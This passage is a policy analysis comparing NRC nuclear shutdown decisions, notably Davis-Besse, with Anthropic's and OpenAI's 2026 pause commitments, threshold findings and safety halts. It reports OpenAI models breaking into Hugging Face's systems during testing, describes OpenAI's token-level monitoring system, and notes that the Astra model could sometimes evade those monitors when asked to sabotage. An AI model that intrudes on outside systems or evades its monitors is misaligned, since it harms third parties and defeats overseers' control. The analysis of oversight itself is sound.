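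The NRC has made other exceptions that are harder to defend. San Onofre 1 stood near active faults, and in 1982 its owner reported that some vital equipment would not survive an earthquake of the size specified in the rules then in force. That August the NRC ordered an upgrade before the reactor could restart. Two years later, state officials said they would stop letting the company charge customers for the plant if it was not running by the end of the year. The NRC then let it restart in November 1984, although the owner had still not complied with the order. Lochbaum calls this decision "truly deplorable", and the NRC's own general counsel had suggested that the legal argument for it would probably fail in court.

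Lochbaum makes a similar charge about two New York Power Authority reactors. The NRC kept FitzPatrick shut until January 1993 while the company dealt with a long list of management failings. Lochbaum says the agency knew that Indian Point 3 had the same failings but let it run until FitzPatrick was back, which kept up the company's power supply. His group also objects that the NRC let the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California keep running with unresolved earthquake problems, although it had shut other plants for similar ones. Lochbaum and his colleagues are campaigners and chose these cases to criticise the agency, but none of the three depends on a subtle reading of the rules.

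### The order that the NRC drafted for Davis-Besse

The best record of how the NRC weighs such a decision comes from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The agency's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the case and reported in December 2002. An engineer's email to the NRC reproduces Bell's report in full (Arora, 2013).

A reactor of this type has a thick steel lid, and nozzles pass through it to guide the control rods that regulate the chain reaction. In early 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles. A crack that went all the way round could make a nozzle shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Each reactor had to be shut down for the inspection.

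By mid-November, the owners of 11 reactors had inspected them, agreed to inspect them by the deadline or, in one case, obtained a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage on 30 March 2002. Inspectors had found cracks in all six of the other reactors with the same basic design.

The licence for Davis-Besse allowed no leaks from the nozzles and required FirstEnergy to shut the reactor down completely within 30 hours if anyone identified one. The company's own analysis estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, but nobody had seen a leak, and nobody could look properly without first shutting down the reactor. The licence condition therefore could not force the shutdown needed to check whether the plant was complying with it.

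NRC staff drafted a shutdown order to get around this. They argued that without an inspection they lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, which is legally enough to justify an order. The agency's lawyers did not object. The order went to the five commissioners on 21 November, and staff could have issued it about a week later.

On 27 November an NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. Within hours, the company offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned. Until then, it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, keep more backup equipment available and give its operators extra training.

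Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three wanted the order. For the second vote, the official running the meeting asked whether they expected a nozzle to fail, or any other serious safety event, before 16 February, and nobody did. The director of the reactor office asked the three dissenters whether they wanted to lodge a formal disagreement, and they said they did not feel strongly enough. The NRC dropped the order, although its staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles for such decisions.

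FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February as agreed. The Inspector General reports that inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, including nine that went deep enough to leak. While repairing them, workers discovered that acid in the leaking water had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. GAO reports that the lining was not designed to hold pressure. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another two to 13 months.

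After that the agency was much firmer. In a letter of 13 March, it said the plant could not restart without its approval (NRC, 2002). It withheld that approval for two years, and the shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### Was the NRC wrong to wait?

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of stopping early. Staff admitted to him that they had considered the cost, which agency policy allowed so long as safety came first. He also thought the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant, although the legal test was only whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. Many staff told him they would not act against an owner without absolute proof of a violation.

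Staff had chosen the 31 December deadline for convenience, to give owners five months to find scarce inspection equipment. The commissioners' advisers then asked why the reactor would be safe on that day but unsafe on the next, and nobody had a good answer. The same objection applies to any fixed date, however well chosen, so it is a poor reason to move a deadline.

The commission rejected most of the report. Its chairman, Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the NRC had always invited owners to justify a later date, and that FirstEnergy had done so. By his account, the staff had agreed unanimously that waiting until 16 February raised no significant safety concern. He added that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and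 that the staff had not known about the corrosion. Meserve accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner (they took a year) and made sure that they and the company had the same understanding of the safety measures.

He was right about hindsight, because nobody at the meeting knew the reactor had a hole in its lid. His other points are weaker. The staff were unanimous only on the second question, and he did not mention the three votes for the order. His claim that they had predicted the cracks correctly also counts against him, because the reactor office's director told the Inspector General that the evidence had pointed to cracks and probably leaks. A leak would have breached the plant's licence. The staff expected that breach but allowed the reactor to run because nobody had confirmed it.

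The two sides also disagree about whether the NRC ever meant to issue the order. The director told the Inspector General that he had not been ready to issue it because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis, and that he had sent it up only to put the commissioners "on notice". Meserve replied that no senior official remembered him saying so, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. FirstEnergy's president said that he had offered to shut down before the deadline if NRC staff remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The director confirmed that the company had offered to stop without an order. The draft did have some effect, since FirstEnergy brought its shutdown forward by six weeks after hearing about it.

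GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant. Its staff had instead used the guidance for licence changes, which did not specify how much weight to give each safety factor. GAO's consultants thought the NRC's risk estimate was badly flawed, and GAO added that even this estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted. The NRC (2004) called that last claim "not factually correct". It also refused to write the guidance GAO recommended, saying that it already had enough. Lochbaum (2013), in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, notes that GAO had already faulted the NRC for the same lack of guidance in 1997, and says that the problem persisted.

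### Are licence terms a precedent for AI triggers?

Nuclear shutdown rules are a precedent for letting a company draft its own stop conditions. Reactor owners know their plants better than the regulator does, and conditions that began as their own proposals can require them to shut down within hours, at a cost that may exceed a million dollars a day. These conditions are also far more exact than anything in the AI policies. They set numerical limits and deadlines, and specify what must be working before the reactor can run normally again. They make no exception for an operator whose competitor keeps running with faulty equipment.

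Nuclear shutdown rules are a poor precedent for a company that polices itself. A reactor owner must propose limits to get a licence, and after approval it needs the NRC's consent to change them. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can change the company's policy after consulting its trust. A voluntary AI policy is more like the limits an applicant proposes before the NRC has reviewed them or made them binding. Whether any AI law makes such a policy binding, like a licence condition, is a separate question.

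Nuclear engineers can also write triggers more easily, because they can measure pressure or test a pump. AI developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. They are then in much the same position as the NRC's staff in November 2001, who had strong signs of a problem but no confirmation. The law supported the staff, and they would have lost nothing themselves if the reactor had stopped, but they still let it run. An AI company would lose revenue by pausing, so it would need to specify in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI does this in its rule for its training monitors, under which doubt is a reason to pause.

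## What became of Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic's promise to pause stood from September 2023 until February 2026, and there is no sign that the company ever halted work because of it. Nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It then delayed training its next model, although no written rule required the delay.

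### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

Anthropic built its first policy, released in 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. It committed to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet provide the safeguards for them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

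The promise was much more definite about the next step than about later ones. Anthropic explained in 2026 that it had specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models. The company had therefore promised to stop if it could not meet requirements for the most dangerous models that it had not yet written.

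Anthropic also put an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describe how the clause widened. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was probably imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was not malicious.

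In the same update, Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the rules for determining when it needed them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped its prespecified tests and a fixed sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support precise figures. Instead, it had to make a positive case that each model was still well short of a threshold. That put the burden of proof on the company, but made it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic had reached a threshold.

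Anthropic also stopped treating one threshold as an automatic trigger. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. After October 2024, such a model would only prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for those safeguards.

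In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below. It said the commitment was unnecessarily complex because dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups. Two months later, it released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. On a plain reading of the old commitment, it would have needed to define the ASL-4 tests by then.

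### The security standard in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which defines the kinds of attackers a developer must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state, sophisticated or not. On 22 May, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards and released Claude Opus 4.

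In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not call for protection against employees capable of stealing the model's weights. Its main concern was biological weapons, and it thought the danger came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

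The argument about numbers is incomplete, because a single employee who published stolen weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The argument about likelihood is better, although it depends on how far Anthropic can trust its staff. The main problem is that Anthropic relaxed part of its own standard just before it had to comply. It did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the earlier version. If it could not, the change let it avoid a delay or a breach of its own policy; otherwise, the change weakened its written security requirements for little benefit.

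Anthropic did not pause. It had not established that its model had crossed the biological threshold, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It later wrote that it had done so on its own and at reasonable cost. A pause was required only if a model was dangerous and the safeguards were missing, and by Anthropic's account the safeguards were ready. This was the closest the company came to having to pause, but the change of 14 May makes it a poor test of whether Anthropic would have done so.

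### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund say it changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could loosen if its rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise because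 of a forecast about its competitors, not because a pause had done any harm. The forecast is plausible, but the argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers, which Campos expected every developer to believe about itself.

A second reason was that the thresholds had proved far vaguer than Anthropic expected. After its quick biology tests were inconclusive, the company supported a long laboratory trial. It found the trial's results ambiguous too, partly because developers had stronger models by the time such a study ended. Anthropic could add safeguards early despite the doubt, as it did in May 2025. But it found that it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act when it was uncertain itself.

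The later levels also looked unattainable for a company acting alone. Anthropic cited the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND had called that level "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed such protection, but they were not. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

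Finally, a pause clause gives a company an incentive not to acknowledge that it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report this as part of Anthropic's case. Declaring a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a halt, and failing to declare it could have misled the public about the risk.

Their own first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but it improved as they studied the details. They compare three things Anthropic could have done:

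- keep the promise and really pause when it fell short, which would mean dropping behind its rivals
- keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not
- drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks and plans

They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. They also value the regular risk reports that Anthropic promised in exchange, because these cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead.

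This defence works only if Anthropic would not have paused even with the clause in place. Williams and Freund say they had already thought a pause unlikely, and if they were right, the clause restrained the company much less than its wording suggested. They still expect its removal to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports, and that Anthropic will be evaluating its own work.

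Anthropic also had more than three options. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did. They add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

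The rewrite also removed a more immediate commitment. Under the previous version, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold for automated research, at which Anthropic merely recommends that the whole industry make a strong safety argument.

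### Had staff called the promise binding?

Some people who followed Anthropic closely felt misled. One critic, replying to the post in which Karnofsky defended the new version, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic had been asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. According to the critic, the employees replied that the policy was the explicit commitment people should hold the company to. The critic wrote that they had said Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but not that the policy depended on competitors adopting something similar. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

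Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He had always expected such an untried kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he pointed out that his writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses. The first critic agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent in their private conversations.

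Outsiders can check the documents, though not those conversations. Karnofsky described what Anthropic had given up as "implied unilateral commitments". "Implied" is too weak, since in October 2024 the company wrote of "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. He is right that the commitment was never unconditional, because the footnote about rivals, which an attentive reader could have found, was there from the start and had become quite broad. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was and failed to correct them, and the evidence supports this view.

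### The threshold for automated research

The higher threshold that survived the rewrite concerned AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and Anthropic had trouble defining it. Under the February 2026 definition, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again on 8 July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the July version, Anthropic measures the doubling of progress against both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

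The cut-off date for the company's next risk report, published in August, was a week after that revision. In the report, Anthropic said leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR then examined the unredacted version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then.

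METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the documents, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Anthropic's statement was true, but nobody reading it would have guessed that the company was within 2 percent of its own limit. No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to be confident whether such a figure is above or below 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

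A broader METR assessment, published the same day, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic had withheld some of the supporting material, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers move faster.

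Anthropic changed its assessment in the documents for its public share offering, which Zinner quotes. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

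Letting expectations count makes sense because the models in a benchmark trend are the product of research already done, so a company that waits for the trend will always react late. But outsiders can't check the finding. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

The episode gives some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. The threshold no longer carried a general duty to pause, and the company declared early, based on a forecast, that it had met it. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong reason to wait. But the August report shows that removing the duty did not make Anthropic fully candid. The company also made the declaration in a filing where misleading investors can bring legal liability, which may have mattered as much as the policy change.

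### What the finding set off

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things, none of which involves stopping:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI
- systematically assess how its models behave, partly by examining their internal workings
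- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its established bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting them
- report its progress and findings, with at least one outside reviewer

Anthropic had already met one of these goals, on finding jailbreaks, before it declared the threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with recent bug bounties on its biological weapons filters.

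Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far stricter. Under them, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take controls that even the chief executive couldn't get around. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard for less capable models had to cover. It now thinks a developer at the higher threshold should guard against them, but it hasn't bound itself to do so.

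The finding could also have triggered Appendix A's promises to delay, but only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its close rivals had strong safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes a clear lead hard to show, and Anthropic has not publicly claimed that either condition holds.

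### The delay, the release hold and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the delay and that "we undertook it proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company may extend the delay if it is still not satisfied in January.

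He announced two other restrictions. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

| Measure | What stops | What can continue | When it ends |
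|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied |
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | Use of models already released | When Anthropic's misuse filters improve |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Other uses of that model | 14 days after the wait begins |

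No written trigger required any of the three. In the passage on the delay, Amodei cited neither the threshold finding of 10 November nor the policy. The closest wording in the policy is Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is not a commitment. The finding may still have influenced Amodei, since the delay came within weeks of it and he wanted the time for security and alignment, two of the areas where Anthropic had planned more work. But the policy calls for that work alongside training and doesn't require training to wait for it.

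Anthropic was also under pressure that autumn. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nobody outside the company can say how much this pressure contributed to the voluntary halt, but it makes the halt easier to explain.

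### How much the delay cost, and how much time it bought

If Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining in November, the delay did hold up its own work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the share sale raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic could therefore afford the expense better than most companies. Its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do the business much harm, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

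The delay may have done little for safety either. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model behind the estimate slightly understated the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can presumably begin pretraining with better methods than it had in November. The estimate measures how much time the delay gives the rest of the world, not how much Anthropic loses, and a company could lose weeks on a product while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

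Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effects can add up, whereas the training delay happens once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates have wide ranges and depend on assumptions about how much one generation of AI speeds up the next.

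Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but said it didn't go far enough. He believes making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and proceed with slow, cautious development if negotiations failed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" even when other companies copy them. He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

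Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about whether the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the next six weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that faking such a public commitment would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. A third emphasised the staff transfers and argued that Anthropic could rationally ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. The first reader's question is the right one, since a company gives up little by halting when it would have taken a break anyway. Anthropic could answer it by publishing its earlier training schedule.

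To its credit, Anthropic went further than its investors had reason to expect. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the share documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A month later, it briefly slowed down on its own.

Anthropic still rejects a general pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to stop whenever its own safeguards were not ready, a much easier condition to meet. Amodei now wants the law to apply something close to the old promise to every developer. He proposes, among other measures, a power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds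 without matching improvements in safety and security.

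## What did OpenAI stop when its own threshold was reached in 2026?

OpenAI stopped parts of its work on Astra for several weeks in the summer of 2026, but never all of it. On 1 September it rated the model Critical for cyberattacks, the level at which its framework calls for a halt to further development. It released the model two days later. A security incident had stopped some of the work before OpenAI reached any conclusion about the threshold, so the pause trigger did not cause every stoppage.

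### The pauses that came first

During testing in July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed its workloads (individual training, testing and research jobs) one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

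OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it attributed the pause to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, however, it wrote that the pause had followed the incident and covered only "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's. It has not published the exact dates of the pause. The clearest stoppage of the episode therefore seems to have been mainly a response to an accident, and OpenAI might well have done the same if it had never written a framework.

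### What OpenAI paused on 7 August

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At that point it had not yet decided that Astra had reached the threshold.

OpenAI announced only one halt that day, which applied to internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Astra work that met them could continue, and so could testing, which OpenAI needed to determine whether the model was Critical. The company set no end date for the halt. Instead, each activity could resume once it complied.

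Press reports made the halt sound broader. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had "hit the brakes over what its own AI can do". That fits the new restrictions, which OpenAI imposed because of test results and not because Astra had done any damage. But the company had already slowed down after the July incident.

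### What stayed on hold, and until when

Eleven days later, OpenAI said in a fuller account that some of Astra's training and evaluation met the strictest requirements and was running. "A significant number" of other Astra workloads remained on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. Meanwhile, the company was doing smaller training runs and tests to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

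OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after its announcement about Astra. It has not said when the hold began, only that it held some larger runs for longer than the two-week pause. It's unclear whether the large run had started before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it. These larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so the longest known hold delayed those versions more than the one OpenAI was about to release.

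| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed | What OpenAI required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models executing code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the July incident | In stages | A safer route for executing code, and a check of each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the July incident | After two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
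| Astra work below the new security bar | 7 August | Workload by workload; many still on hold on 18 August | Compliance with the new security requirements |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August | New safety and security requirements for training |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Before 1 September | No published date | Not stated |

OpenAI did not announce a pause in pretraining, the stage that Anthropic delayed in November, in any of these posts. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It also said it had delayed parts of Astra's release. It had not announced a release date in advance, so outsiders can't work out how much later the model came out. Astra reached the public 27 days after OpenAI first said it might be Critical.

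### The monitoring and its 20 percent cost

Work could continue during August partly because OpenAI was monitoring more of it. Before the summer, the company had mainly monitored models in internal use and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It had not monitored the unreleased model involved in the July incident. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do.

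In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available written reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and the most serious alerts can lead staff to pause an activity. On 7 August the company extended the system beyond training and tests to every use of Astra with tools.

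OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", though the figure varied substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Constantin described the amount as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it unless the company monitors everything its machines do. If monitored inference took up a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring at this rate would take 2 percent of the total. The extra compute still matters because monitoring continues after a pause ends, which gives the company a lasting reason to trim its safeguards.

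Monitoring also has limits as a condition for resuming work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, disclosed that the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. But OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was less inclined than Sol to break security rules on its own.

### A rewrite announced while the case was open

On 18 August, while much of the Astra work was on hold, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It wanted the framework to cover safeguards in training and deployment together, and to better account for future models and the settings in which they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way and said most of the framework dated from 2023.

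Letting a company revise a rule while it is deciding how the rule applies to its own product is risky. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before putting it into effect. OpenAI, by contrast, rated and released Astra under the old text. When it announced the rating on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December. Its August announcement doesn't indicate whether the duty to halt will survive.

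### How strong was the case for a Critical rating?

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had encountered some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

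OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

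These results are impressive, but two targets are hardly "many". Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results when it tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a success rate of 39 percent on the Hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for Sol, and that neither model solved any in the Elite group.

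OpenAI deserves some credit for choosing the stricter rating when it could have used Irregular's findings to argue for High. But it gave up less by doing so than it would have in early August, because it declared in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release.

### Release with limits

Some coverage muddled the timing. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) reported, from a press call on 1 September, that Astra needed additional safety measures before launch. By then OpenAI believed it already had them, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its leadership made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group.

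OpenAI held back much of Astra's hacking ability. In ordinary use, Astra completed only 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a particular flaw can be attacked. With Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted security professionals, it completed 92 percent. OpenAI initially gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

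This measure is narrower than withholding the model and cost OpenAI much less, since customers could use Astra for everything else. It works only if the restrictions withstand attempts to get around them. OpenAI reported that four private firms attacked the safeguards before release and found no jailbreak that met its criteria for seriousness. OpenAI had engaged those firms itself, and it published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards.

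### The British test in December

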